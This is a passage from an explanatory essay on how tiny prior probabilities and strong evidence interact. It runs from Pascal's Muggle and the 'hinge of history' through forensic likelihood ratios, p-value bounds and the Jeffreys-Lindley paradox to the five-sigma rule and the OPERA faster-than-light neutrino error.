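Later in the story, a colleague of the Muggle's finds simple equations that fit all the astronomical data on dark energy. The Muggle works out that if the equations are correct, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people, whose existence would depend on what we do now. So he rejects the equations, and would do so whatever the telescopes showed. This is a more serious problem than the mugger, because here the penalty leads him to reject ordinary science.

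The penalty does much less harm with smaller numbers. Yudkowsky supposes that the future of the reachable universe holds about 10^80 centuries of life, and that the hundred billion people who have ever lived on Earth are in a position to decide its fate. He puts the prior probability of being one of those people at about one in 10^68. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, which he thinks you can get by looking around the room, provided that hardly anyone elsewhere has experiences like yours.

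Yudkowsky was not satisfied with the penalty himself. He noticed that the Muggle might pay the five dollars without believing the stranger. If the torn sky multiplies the odds by a billion, the Muggle's credence rises to a billion in a googolplex. With a googolplex lives at stake, paying would save an expected billion lives. Yudkowsky found this reasoning suspiciously clever. He said that in the Muggle's place he would decide his prior had been a mistake and listen to the stranger.

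That answer leads to an inconsistency. As with the lottery report, your credence in a claim can't be lower than the chance of seeing some piece of evidence multiplied by the credence you would have after seeing it. Suppose you think there is one chance in a trillion of seeing the sky tear open as the stranger speaks, and that if it did, you would give his claim one chance in a hundred. Your credence now must then be at least one in a hundred trillion. That is vastly more than one in a googolplex, so the stranger's offer looks irresistible again. Yudkowsky admits the inconsistency and excuses it by saying that nobody has the computing power to work out all the implications of their beliefs, but that excuse is weak once somebody has pointed out the implication.

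*Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* calls the penalty "a crude hack" that adjusts beliefs to get an acceptable decision. It argues for adjusting the decision instead, because being known to pay people who make huge promises would attract more of them. But once the sky has opened, the stranger has no need to lie for five dollars, so you should pay. A commenter objects that these practical considerations are trivial beside even a minute chance of saving a googolplex lives. Others think the mistake is to assume that a googolplex lives matter a googolplex times as much as one. If there is a limit to how much any outcome can matter, you can ignore a low enough probability without pretending that it is even lower.

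This solution has its own drawback. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, and give up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of something enormously better. It may be timid, and pass up gains of any size to avoid a tiny increase in risk. If it is neither, it must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* concludes from results like this that the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger is extreme confidence that he is lying or mistaken, but it concedes that penalising large stakes would not stop every reckless gamble and that evidence might undo the penalty.

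### Is this the most influential time in history?

A much milder version of the same argument concerns our century. Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", and William MacAskill replied that the prior probability of this is very low and the evidence is too weak to overcome it. If civilisation lasts n centuries, and you have no reason to favour any of them, the prior probability that a given century is the most influential is 1/n. For a civilisation that lasts a billion years, that is one in ten million.

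Toby Ord, among others, replied that a different prior is at least as reasonable. Influence may be spread unevenly across centuries, because an early century can affect everything that comes after it, and a catastrophe or a permanent settlement of the world's institutions can happen only once. Suppose that each century has the same unknown chance of bringing such an event. After n centuries without one, the rule of succession puts the chance of one in the next century at 1/(n + 2). Counting about 3,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* gives about one in 3,000, and counting only the hundred or so since farming began gives about one in a hundred. Neither figure depends on how long the future lasts, but this prior depends heavily on when you start counting.

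Another reply is that even if we accept MacAskill's prior, the evidence may overcome it. Raising odds of one in ten million to even odds takes only about 23 doublings, fewer than it takes to believe a lottery result, and we know a good deal about our century. For example, everyone still lives on one planet. Suppose this will be true for only 10,000 of the ten million centuries, and there is an even chance that the most influential century is one of those. The probability that it is ours then rises from one in ten million to one in 20,000. Unusually fast economic and technological change might raise it further.

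MacAskill accepts that such facts count for something. He answers the comparison with lotteries by distinguishing "unlikely" results from "fishy" ones. The claim that we live at the most important time is fishy, like a pack of cards dealt in perfect order, because it has an obvious rival explanation, which is that the reasoning behind it is wrong. People in many periods have thought that their own was decisive. If one such argument in a thousand would persuade us by mistake, being persuaded by one can multiply the odds by a thousand at most. The dispute is therefore mostly about which prior to choose and how reliable the arguments are, since the prior is well within the range that evidence can overturn.

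### When a tiny prior behaves like zero

If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody swapped the coin you drew from the bag of 10^30 for a two-headed one, a hundred heads would convince you that there had been a swap. The probability that you *drew* the two-headed coin would rise only to about one in 10^21, and a million more heads would not raise it further. The possibility of a swap limits the likelihood ratio. A prior far below the chance of an undetected error behaves like zero as long as the same error could explain all the evidence.

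Kimball Atwood of Science-Based Medicine writes of homeopathy that if a hypothesis has a prior close to zero, no amount of confirming data should convince us, especially the error-prone kind that clinical trials produce. Taken literally, this is true only of a prior of exactly zero, so his remark is best read as a claim about trials that share a bias. Suppose homeopathy has a prior of one in a trillion, and there is a one in a hundred chance that some bias common to the trials would make them all succeed even if homeopathy didn't work. However many succeed, the posterior cannot exceed about one in ten billion. More trials of the same kind could not overcome the low prior, as Atwood says, but trials that removed the bias could.

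Astronomers face a similar limit when they look for alien life by ruling out every other explanation. Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, show that you cannot reach odds of 99 to 1 in favor of alien life unless you assign a prior probability below 1% to the possibility that some undiscovered natural process could explain the observation. They recommend searching in areas where our knowledge of natural processes is nearly complete.

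Human error should also limit how low a prior goes, just as it limited how far a safety report could lower the odds of a catastrophe. It would be inconsistent to allow for human error in the evidence but not in the argument for a tiny prior. But you can't raise every tiny probability this way. In a fair lottery with 10^30 tickets, giving each ticket one chance in a billion would make the probabilities add up to far more than 1. The correction makes sense only when an error in the argument would favour this particular claim, rather than any of 10^30 claims equally.

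### Asking a sceptic what would change their mind

People rarely state their priors, but asking a sceptic what evidence would persuade them can show whether they give a claim any probability above zero. The rule that makes Yudkowsky's answer inconsistent also explains why this works. If a sceptic says that a certain observation would bring them to 50%, and that there is a one-in-a-million chance of making it, their prior must be at least one in two million. Kipping and Wright use the term "dogmatic experimenter" for someone who sincerely says that no possible observation would move them, and they advise such people not to waste their time on experiments. Believers who are certain of a claim should be asked the same question.

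Jaynes refused to be persuaded by experiments like Soal's, and Earman by eyewitness reports of alien abduction, but neither had a prior of zero. Some people can't name any evidence that would persuade them because they have never thought about it or don't know what a laboratory could measure.

A sceptic's prior can be unreasonable even if they can name evidence that would change their mind. They may ask for evidence that nobody could provide, or for evidence so strong that only an absurdly low prior would require it. They may also be wrong about how they would react, and think of a new possible error once the evidence arrives. That might be reasonable, because the error was possible all along. It helps to ask in advance which errors the sceptic would still suspect after seeing the evidence, so that an experimenter can try to rule them out.

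## Can evidence be reported without choosing a prior?

A sceptic and a believer may agree on how improbable a given score would be under pure guessing, even if they never agree on how improbable telepathy is. The odds form of Bayes' theorem seems to let the investigator report the likelihood ratio without saying whose prior is right. Each reader can then multiply the ratio by their own prior odds.

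The statistician Richard Royall built a theory of evidence on this idea in 1997. He argued that deciding what to believe or what to do requires a prior, but measuring the strength of the evidence does not. Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) states and then attacks the principle he relied on, which is that data favour one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first, and that the likelihood ratio measures by how much.

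Whatever the prior, if a hypothesis is false and its stated rival is true, the chance that the ratio will favour the false one by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. Each such result is at least k times as probable under the false hypothesis as under the true one, and the probabilities under the false hypothesis can't add up to more than 1. For example, a fair coin will produce a ratio of a million in favour of the two-headed coin only about one time in a million.

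### Leaving the prior to the court

Courts have a practical reason to like this arrangement. A scientist who compares a bloodstain with a suspect's blood may know nothing about the alibi or the motive, and should not decide how probable guilt was before the test.

In a 2015 guideline, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) said that experts should report how probable their findings are under each side's account of events, not how probable the accounts are. If there is no alternative account to compare, they should say that they are not reporting the value of the findings. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) supplies a paragraph for experts to put in their reports, explaining that support for one account does not by itself make that account more likely than the other. Confusing the probability of the findings under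 an account with the probability of the account itself is known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

The guideline also translates ratios into words. On ENFSI's sample scale, a ratio between 2 and 10 is "weak support" and one above a million is "extremely strong support". Twenty heads in a row from a coin drawn from the bag of a million would count as "extremely strong support", yet the probability that the coin is two-headed would be only 51%. The label describes the evidence correctly, but a juror who didn't know about the bag would probably think the coin was almost certainly two-headed.

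### An upper limit on the evidence in a p-value

Most scientific papers report a p-value instead of a likelihood ratio. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. It can't serve as a likelihood ratio because it includes more extreme results that nobody observed and leaves out how probable the result would be if the effect were real. But it does limit how large the ratio could be.

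Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, credit one such limit to the statistician Thomas Sellke and his co-authors. If there is no effect, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the probability density is 1 everywhere. If there is an effect, small p-values are more common. A simple way to represent this is a density of a × p^(a − 1), where a lies between 0 and 1 and a lower value means more crowding towards zero. Since the density without an effect is 1, this expression is also the likelihood ratio. The value of a that makes it as large as possible is −1/ln p, and substituting that value gives

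**largest likelihood ratio = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)**

for any p below 1/e, or about 0.37. The last two columns of the table show the highest posterior this allows for readers with two different priors.

| p-value | Largest ratio | Posterior from a prior of 50% | Posterior from a prior of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 71% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 8 | 89% | 0.8% |
| 0.005 | 14 | 93% | 1.4% |
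| 0.001 | 53 | 98% | 5% |

A p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for publication in many fields, is therefore weaker evidence for an effect than two heads in a row are for a two-headed coin. Many scientists take it to mean that the chance of a false positive is 5%. That would be true only if you were at least 89% sure the effect was real before the experiment.

The limit does depend on some assumptions about the alternative. For the usual tests, it holds if, under the alternative, positive and negative effects of the same size are equally likely and small effects are more likely than large ones. If you could pick the exact effect that best fits the data, the ratio at p = 0.05 would be nearly 7. But you could only pick that effect after seeing the data, so the ratio would tend to overstate the evidence for the alternative.

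### Working back to the prior

You can also run Bayes' theorem backwards, by choosing a posterior and solving for the prior that would produce it. A posterior of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If the likelihood ratio is 100, the prior odds must have been at least 19/100, a probability of 16%. With a ratio of 10, the same posterior needs a prior of 66%, and with a ratio of a million, about one in 53,000. An investigator can report these figures and let readers decide whether their own priors were that high.

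The statistician I. J. Good proposed this method in 1950, using telepathy as his example. Someone who correctly guesses n random digits in a row produces a ratio of 10^n in favour of telepathy over luck. After twenty correct guesses, anyone whose prior odds on telepathy were above one in 10^20 should think it more likely than luck. Good wanted people to imagine such results and infer their priors from how many correct guesses it would take to change their minds.

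Held and colleagues apply a similar method to the RECOVERY trial of steroids for Covid patients. In the data they use, 29% of the 324 patients who took the drug died, compared with 41% of the 683 who didn't. They find that you would remain unconvinced only if you had been 95% sure beforehand that the drug could not cut the odds of death by more than about 16%. An earlier trial twice the size of this one that had found no difference would give you that much confidence, but a sceptic without evidence of that kind would find it hard to justify.

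Some statisticians regard this as cheating because it lets people choose a prior to get the answer they want. I think that is a risk only if nobody looks at the prior afterwards, and the exercise is meant to make people look at it.

A prior is harder to judge when a finding is unexpected. Held and colleagues describe a test for such cases that uses only the new result. You work out the sceptical prior that would be just strong enough to neutralise the result, then check whether the result is surprising even under that prior. One version requires a p-value below about 0.0056. Such a test may screen out weakly supported discoveries, but it sets the same standard for telepathy as for a new headache pill. Anyone who wants extraordinary claims to meet a higher standard needs a prior from another source.

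### Checking a whole set of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis checks whether a conclusion or decision stays the same for every prior in some set, instead of looking for a single right prior. If it does, it is *prior-robust* over that set. Suppose the ratio is 100 and people's priors run from one in a thousand to one in ten. Their posteriors then run from 9% to 92%, so they won't all think the claim is probably true. But if further research would be worth its cost at any probability above 5%, they should all support the research.

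Someone still has to choose the set of priors. If it includes a prior of zero, no evidence can make the claim probable under every prior in the set. Leaving out sceptics' priors makes agreement easier to reach. Reporting the range of priors at least lets readers check whether it includes their own.

### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

So far the investigator has had a likelihood ratio to report. Anyone can calculate it for the bag of coins, because a two-headed coin and a fair coin each have a definite chance of landing heads. "This coin is biased" is much vaguer, since it doesn't specify a chance of heads. Most of the claims people argue about are vague in this way. The claim that telepathy exists, for example, does not imply any particular rate of correct guesses. Royall generally kept to hypotheses that give the data a definite probability, and Error Statistics objects that this restricts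 his account from the start.

If a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, the result is 7.5 times as probable for a coin that lands heads exactly 60% of the time as for a fair one. But if you only suspected a bias, and thought every chance of heads from 0 to 100% equally likely, you have to average the probability of 60 heads over all those chances. This average is slightly lower than the probability for a fair coin, so the same tosses now favour the fair coin by 1.1 to 1. A likelihood ratio that uses such an average is called a *Bayes factor*, and the weights in the average are a prior on the details of the hypothesis.

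More data can make the discrepancy larger. In each row of the next table, the number of heads is two standard deviations above half, with a p-value of about 0.05.

| Tosses | Heads | Ratio favouring the best-fitting bias | Bayes factor favouring a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 7.4 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 501,000 | 7.4 | 108 |

By a significance test, all three results are equally good evidence of bias, but the Bayes factor in the last row is strong evidence that the coin is fair. This is the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox, named after Lindley and his fellow statistician Harold Jeffreys. It arises because the hypothesis of an unknown bias spreads its probability over a wide range of results, such as 10% or 80% heads, and a million tosses rule out nearly all of them. That hypothesis therefore gave little probability to results near the observed 50.1%, while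 the fair-coin hypothesis gave them much more.

The outcome depends on how widely you spread the prior probability. If you had expected any bias to be tiny, with a chance of heads between 49.8% and 50.2%, the same million tosses would favour bias by about 2.3 to 1. A prior that allows every possible bias is harmless if you only want to estimate the chance of heads, since you'll get 50.1% either way, but it matters a great deal if you want to know whether there is any bias at all.

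Sometimes the data are strong enough that the choice of prior matters little. In the RECOVERY trial, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect peaks at about 149, and according to Held and colleagues it stays above 10 across a wide range of priors. The narrowest of these gives 95% probability to the drug changing the odds of death by less than about a quarter. The widest spreads the same 95% over changes as large as a factor of a hundred billion. Nearly every sensible prior falls between the two, so the evidence can be called strong without choosing one. By contrast, statisticians who reanalysed Daniel Bem's experiments on precognition disagreed in large part because they chose different priors on the size of the effect.

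### Forty-four trillion planets

Astronomers who look for life by its chemical traces have two unknown numbers to deal with. One is the fraction of planets on which life produces the signal, f. The other is the chance that something lifeless produces it, b. If the instrument is perfect, the probability of a positive result from any one planet is

1 − (1 − f) × (1 − b)

In *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (May 2026), Kipping calculated how many positive results it would take to reach a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of life if you had no opinion about either number.

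The obvious way to have no opinion is to treat all values of f and b as equally likely. Suppose that all N planets test positive. If there is no life, the probability of this is 1/(N + 1), the same average that Bayes found for a run of successes. If there may be life, the probability is larger by a factor of

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

This sum grows very slowly. A proposed NASA telescope, the Habitable Worlds Observatory, might examine about 25 planets. If all of them tested positive, the Bayes factor would be only 3.9, and reaching 10 would take 12,366 positives. Strong evidence against life would take only nine planets, all testing negative.

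There are other ways to have no opinion. Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. With that prior on both numbers, Kipping estimates that it would take some 44 trillion positives. A third prior, which he designed to make every possible number of positives equally likely, requires about 67 trillion. (Both are approximations that leave out constant terms. Keeping the constants brings them down to roughly 390 billion and 37 trillion, which is no help to anyone building a telescope.)

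f and b play identical roles in the formula, so a long run of positives shows that at least one of them is close to 1, but not which. Someone agnostic about b has to take seriously the possibility that nearly every lifeless planet would test positive. If you rule out values of b above 90% and otherwise keep the first prior, 14 positives are enough. With a cap of 99% you need 83, with 99.9% you need 461, and with 99.99% you need 2,165. Kipping finds it hard to imagine how anyone could argue for 99.9% over 99.99%. Two astronomers with the same view about how common life is could therefore disagree about whether a survey had found it.

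He proposes collecting a different kind of data, from two groups of planets chosen so that life should be more common in one but false positives equally common in both. If eleven of twelve planets test positive in one group and only two of twelve in the other, a shared rate of false positives is a poor explanation. With 24 planets, 40 of the 169 possible combinations of results would be strong evidence for life, even under a prior that treats all values as equally likely. Such groups are hard to find, because most differences that affect life would probably affect the chemistry too. He tentatively suggests comparing planets that have a habitable neighbour with planets that don't, in case life spreads between neighbours.

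### The alternatives inside "false"

Even a perfectly precise claim can be false in several ways, as the weighted coins in the bag showed. If A1, A2 and so on are the ways in which a claim H could be false, the denominator of the likelihood ratio is

P(E | not-H) = P(E | A1) × P(A1 | not-H) + P(E | A2) × P(A2 | not-H) + …

The second factor in each product is a prior. People can disagree about it just as much as about the reader's prior for H, which the investigator promised to leave alone.

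In its guideline, ENFSI gives the example of a suspect with a considerable amount of a woman's DNA on his fingers. The prosecution alleges a sexual assault, and he says the DNA came from ordinary social contact. The laboratory could truthfully report an enormous likelihood ratio in favour of the DNA being hers rather than a stranger's, but nobody disputes that it is hers. ENFSI warns that a court might mistake this ratio for extremely strong support for the allegation of assault.

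The ratio depends heavily on the alternative. Suppose the probability of finding that much DNA is one half after an assault, one in fifty after social contact, and one in a billion if the two never met. The ratio in favour of assault is then 25 against social contact and 500 million against their never having met. If the alternative is that he is innocent, the ratio depends on how often an innocent man in his position would have had such contact. If half of such men would have, the ratio is 50, and if one in a hundred would have, it is 2,500. ENFSI notes that the alternative "he has nothing to do with it" may produce the largest ratio, and tells experts not to choose it for that reason.

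The denominator of the likelihood ratio should also include the possibility of error. According to ENFSI, the match probabilities that DNA experts report leave out the chance that the laboratory made a mistake. If a laboratory reported a false match one time in ten thousand, the likelihood ratio could not exceed ten thousand, however rare the profile.

In *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, Lund and Iyer (2022), statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, take this worry further. They argue that an expert's likelihood ratio is as personal as anyone's prior. Under Bayes' theorem, you multiply your prior odds by your own likelihood ratio, not somebody else's. In court, you learn that an expert reported a certain number, so your ratio is the probability of that report if the suspect were the source, divided by its probability if he weren't. If you think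 examiners would report a ratio of a million for one in 500 suspects who weren't the source, your own ratio is at most 500. Lund and Iyer would therefore like experts to publish how often their methods give the right answer in tests with known answers.

The objection is logically sound, but it has more force in some cases than in others. If someone tells you that twenty heads in a row are 2^20 times as probable with a two-headed coin as with a fair one, you can check the arithmetic without knowing their track record. But if an examiner says from experience that two signatures look alike, you need to know the examiner's track record.

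The Forensic Science Regulator draws a similar distinction. An expert with a large and relevant set of data should report the ratio to two significant figures. If the data are limited but other experts can inspect them, the expert should give only an order of magnitude. An expert who relies on experience alone should use words instead of numbers and warn the court that other experts might disagree.

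Both sides can accept a likelihood ratio when they agree on which two hypotheses are in dispute and how probable each makes the data, and have no third explanation in mind. Disputes over extraordinary claims seldom meet these conditions, because the sceptic usually suspects an error or a trick that the reported ratio leaves out. In such cases it is better to give a separate ratio for each rival explanation. Mrs Stewart's card guesses favoured telepathy over luck by a factor of 10^136, but hardly favoured it over fraud. Soal's supporters and Jaynes could have accepted both figures and still disagreed about how likely fraud was to begin with.

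## Why do physicists demand five sigma, and what went wrong with the faster-than-light neutrinos?

Particle physicists usually apply the same standard for announcing a discovery, whether it is expected or revolutionary. The data must differ from the predictions of known physics by at least five standard deviations, or *five sigma*. If known physics is correct, chance will produce a difference that large only about once in 3.5 million tries. Lyons (2023), in *Five sigma revisited*, compares this to correctly guessing 22 coin tosses in a row.

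The number of sigmas is a p-value in another form. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) explains that physicists first calculate the p-value, then find how far along a bell curve they must go for the remaining tail to have the same probability.

On 4 July 2012, two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced a new particle at about five sigma. It turned out to be the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted decades earlier. Understanding Uncertainty's *Explaining 5-sigma for the Higgs* compares reports of this figure. One of the teams, ATLAS, correctly said that only one experiment in three million would see such a strong signal "in a universe without a Higgs". Live Science committed the prosecutor's fallacy by turning this into a 1 in 3.5 million chance that the signal wasn't real. Forbes also committed it,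 saying the chances were less than one in a million that the particle was not the Higgs boson, and made a second mistake, because ruling out a fluke does not show which particle you have found.

### How strong is five-sigma evidence?

The upper limit on the evidence in a p-value also applies here. Sellke (2017) finds in *On the Interpretation of P-Values* that this limit works well for one-sided tests, which physicists use when they look for an excess of events.

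| Sigma | Chance of such data with no effect | Largest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 41 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 85,000 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 18 million |
| 8 | 1 in 1,600 trillion | 17 trillion |

A five-sigma result therefore favours a new effect by at most about 85,000 to 1, not 3.5 million to 1. That is slightly stronger evidence than sixteen heads in a row from a coin drawn from the bag of a million, and would make the probability that the coin is two-headed at most 8%. The limit assumes that the claim does not specify exactly how large the effect is. If a theory had predicted exactly the effect that the experiment found, the ratio could reach about 270,000 to 1, on Cousins's figures for a bell curve.

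*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) adds that although a low upper limit shows that the evidence is weak, a high one does not show that it is strong. Lyons (2013) gives an example in *Discovering the Significance of 5σ*. Suppose you expect one event if a new particle doesn't exist and ten if it does, and you see ten. This 5.2-sigma result favours the particle by more than a million to one. Now suppose you run the experiment ten times as long, so that you expect ten events without the particle and a hundred with it, and you see 31. This result is 5.3 sigma, yet it favours the *absence* of the particle by 120 million to one. Neither theory predicted anything like 31 events, so it would be sensible to look for a third explanation.

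### Lyons's reasons for the convention

Louis Lyons, a particle physicist at Imperial College London and Oxford, has collected the usual arguments for five sigma. One is that many three-sigma and four-sigma effects have disappeared when physicists collected more data. In 2015, for example, both teams that had found the Higgs saw more pairs of photons than expected at one energy, but the excess was absent from their larger samples in 2016. Five sigma doesn't guarantee that an effect is real, and Lyons suggests checking whether five-sigma claims fail less often than four-sigma ones.

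Physicists also search in many places at once. If a search amounts to a hundred independent tests, a three-sigma bump will appear somewhere by chance in about one search in eight, but a five-sigma bump in only about one in 35,000. Lyons describes an archaeologist who noticed that two stones at Stonehenge lined up with a particular ancient monument in France, and calculated that this was very unlikely to be an accident. But the chance that some pair of stones would line up with some ancient monument somewhere is more than 50%.

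You can correct for this *look-elsewhere effect* by calculating the chance of a fluke anywhere in the search, but physicists disagree about how widely to define the search. A student might count only their own analysis, while CERN's director-general might count every analysis of CERN's data. Physicists therefore usually apply the five-sigma rule to the uncorrected figure, as they did for the Higgs, and rely on the high threshold to compensate for the missing correction.

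Physicists also have to allow for systematic errors, which are hard to estimate and don't average out as data accumulate, because they affect every measurement in a similar way. If they are the main source of uncertainty and a team has underestimated them by a factor of two, a five-sigma result is really a 2.5-sigma one. The chance that a fluke would produce such a result rises from 1 in 3.5 million to 1 in 160, and the largest possible likelihood ratio falls from 85,000 to 12. *Bayesian Calibrated Significance Levels Applied to the Spectral Tilt and Hemispherical Asymmetry* (2007), a paper on the radiation left over from the Big Bang, estimates that undetected systematic errors typically shift a result by about one sigma. It concludes that five sigma may be necessary for odds of even 150 to 1.

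Finally, Lyons thinks physicists are using a prior without admitting it. He calls this the "subconscious Bayes' factor", though what he describes is the prior odds. For example, physicists would need extremely strong evidence to accept that proton collisions fail to conserve energy, because they find the idea so implausible. He says there is "sense" in the maxim about extraordinary claims.

### The statisticians' objections

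Six days after the Higgs announcement, the statistician Tony O'Hagan sent his Bayesian colleagues a question that Dennis Lindley had prompted. In *Higgs Boson*, O'Hagan recounts arguing that a standard as extreme as five sigma made sense only if the particle had a tiny prior probability or a false announcement would be disastrous. Neither seemed to be the case. In a reply reproduced in *more on statistical reasoning and higgs* (2012), Lyons called the rule "an unfortunate tradition" that journal editors followed more readily than physicists did.

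Other physicists and statisticians told O'Hagan that a false announcement would have been disastrous. The search had taken 45 years and billions of dollars, and the field might have lost its credibility and funding after a retraction. One correspondent mentioned the "pentaquark", a particle that another team had reported at 5.6 sigma before having to retract the claim.

O'Hagan also objected that almost any hypothesis of "no effect" will fail a significance test given enough data, because no quantity is exactly zero. This is a good objection in much of social science, but Cousins argues that particle physics is different. Physicists often have good reason to think that a law holds far more precisely than they can measure, and even a tiny departure from it could reveal a new force. In the late 1970s, for example, an experiment in California found that electrons scattered with a left-right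 asymmetry of about one part in ten thousand, which confirmed a theory that won its creators the Nobel Prize.

After reading more than thirty replies, O'Hagan concluded that the five-sigma rule is a "fudge". He thought physicists would happily announce a discovery if they were 99.99% sure of it and could justify that figure rigorously. But they can't quantify everything that might have gone wrong, so they demand an absurdly high significance from the part of the uncertainty they can calculate.

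This fits the Higgs case well. With a likelihood ratio of 85,000, anyone whose prior was above about 11% would be more than 99.99% sure that the signal was not a fluke. Most physicists expected the Higgs to exist, so their remaining doubt was mainly about mistakes. A second detector reduced that doubt more than extra sigmas would have, because the two teams had separate equipment and data, and their analyses shared only some assumptions.

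### A threshold that depends on the claim

Lyons would like to replace the single threshold with a graded one. He suggested levels for fourteen searches, including these five, to start a discussion:

| Search | Degree of surprise | Look-elsewhere effect | Systematic errors a concern? | Sigma needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single top quarks | None | None | No | 3 |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Unknown mass | Medium | 5 |
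| Gravitational waves | None | Enormous | Yes | 7 |
| Supersymmetric particles | Surprising | Very large | Yes | 7 |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | None | Yes | More than 8 |

Established theory predicts that top quarks are sometimes produced singly, so failing to find single top quarks would have been more surprising than finding them. Gravitational waves were also expected, but they could arrive at any time and in many forms, so there were many opportunities for noise to produce a false detection.

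The proposal is close to the Bayesian reading of the maxim, but sigmas measure only how well the data exclude chance and the errors the team has allowed for. An eight-sigma result could overcome odds of a trillion to one if nothing else could imitate the effect. Lyons himself says it would be far better to deal with uncertain systematic errors directly than to raise the threshold for everyone. When he proposed requiring more than eight sigma for faster-than-light neutrinos, a six-sigma claim of that kind had recently turned out to be wrong.

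### Sixty nanoseconds early

OPERA was a detector in a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. CERN, 730 kilometres away, sent it a beam of neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. Physicists built OPERA to watch neutrinos change from one type into another, but they could also use it to time their journey.

In September 2011, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that the neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. Light takes about 2.4 million nanoseconds to cover the distance, so the neutrinos seemed to be faster by one part in 40,000 and to finish about 18 metres ahead. The team had timed 16,111 of them over three years. It estimated a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 7.4, which combine to give about 10.1.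 The 60.7-nanosecond lead was six times the combined error, or six sigma.

The result exceeded the usual threshold for a discovery by one sigma, but the team did not call it a discovery. Adam and colleagues wrote that they would keep looking for unknown systematic effects, and they deliberately offered no theoretical interpretation. According to CERN, the team's spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, said that many months of checks had found no instrument fault that could explain the result. He asked for independent measurements.

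Most physicists thought there must be a mistake. Relativity had passed many tests, including one with neutrinos. In 1987, detectors had picked up neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away. If those neutrinos had travelled at the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light, but they came within hours of it.

The supernova neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so perhaps only high-energy neutrinos travelled faster than light. Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, argued against this within days. They calculated that a neutrino travelling faster than light would emit electron-positron pairs, losing about three quarters of its energy with each pair. Hardly any would reach Italy with more than 12.5 GeV (a unit of energy). Yet about half of the 5,489 neutrinos that OPERA had sorted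 by energy were above 20 GeV. A neighbouring experiment, ICARUS, searched the same beam for these pairs and found none. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reports that this limited any excess speed to about a thousandth of OPERA's figure.

The calculation assumes that the usual rules for energy and momentum hold. Someone prepared to give up relativity might give those up too, but that would make the claim even more extraordinary.

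If you gave faster-than-light neutrinos a prior of one in a billion, and an undetected fault that would make neutrinos seem about 60 nanoseconds early a prior of one in a thousand, the fault would be a million times more probable than a violation of relativity. As with Mrs Stewart's card guesses, the data rule out chance but hardly change those odds. The possibility of a fault also limits the likelihood ratio in favour of faster-than-light neutrinos to a thousand, whereas the calculation from the p-value alone would allow 18 million.

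### A loose fibre and a fast clock

One suspicion concerned how the team had matched neutrinos to protons. CERN makes neutrinos by firing protons at a target, and each burst of protons lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, far longer than the effect. The team could not tell when each neutrino had set out, so it had compared the overall patterns of departures and arrivals. In the autumn of 2011, CERN sent bursts only three nanoseconds long so that the team could time each neutrino. *New Chance for Researches on Lorentz Violation* (2012) reports that twenty neutrinos again arrived about 60 nanoseconds early, and that the significance of the revised main result rose to 6.2 sigma.

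The repeat ruled out one possible error, but it used the same detector and the same underground clock. An 8.3-kilometre fibre-optic cable carried the time to that clock from a GPS receiver on the surface. In 2006 and 2007 the team had measured the delay in the fibre as 40,996 nanoseconds, give or take one, and corrected for it. In December 2011 the delay turned out to be 73 nanoseconds longer.

By February 2012, the team had traced the difference to a badly connected fibre. Less light was getting through, so the electronics took longer to register each signal. This put the clock behind and made the neutrinos seem to arrive early, just as visitors seem early if your watch is slow. The clock's oscillator was also running fast by about one part in eight million, which made some neutrinos seem up to 74 nanoseconds late and hid part of the first error.

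After correcting both faults, Adam and colleagues measured an early arrival of 6.5 nanoseconds, with statistical and systematic errors of about 7 and 8 nanoseconds. This is consistent with neutrinos travelling at the speed of light.

The original calculation allowed 7.4 nanoseconds for all systematic errors together, but the loose fibre alone caused an error ten times as large. Collecting more neutrinos would not have exposed the problem. If OPERA had collected an unlimited number, the statistical error would have vanished and the significance would have risen to 60.7 divided by 7.4, or 8.2 sigma, which is above even the threshold that Lyons later suggested.

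Other experiments could expose it with very little data. ICARUS timed seven neutrinos from the short bursts, and Antonello and colleagues found that they arrived 0.3 nanoseconds ahead of light on average, with a statistical error of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 9.0 nanoseconds. These seven were more informative than another sixteen thousand at OPERA would have been, because ICARUS had its own detector and had measured its own fibre delay that December. But ICARUS shared OPERA's GPS link with CERN, so its result alone could not have ruled out a fault in that link.

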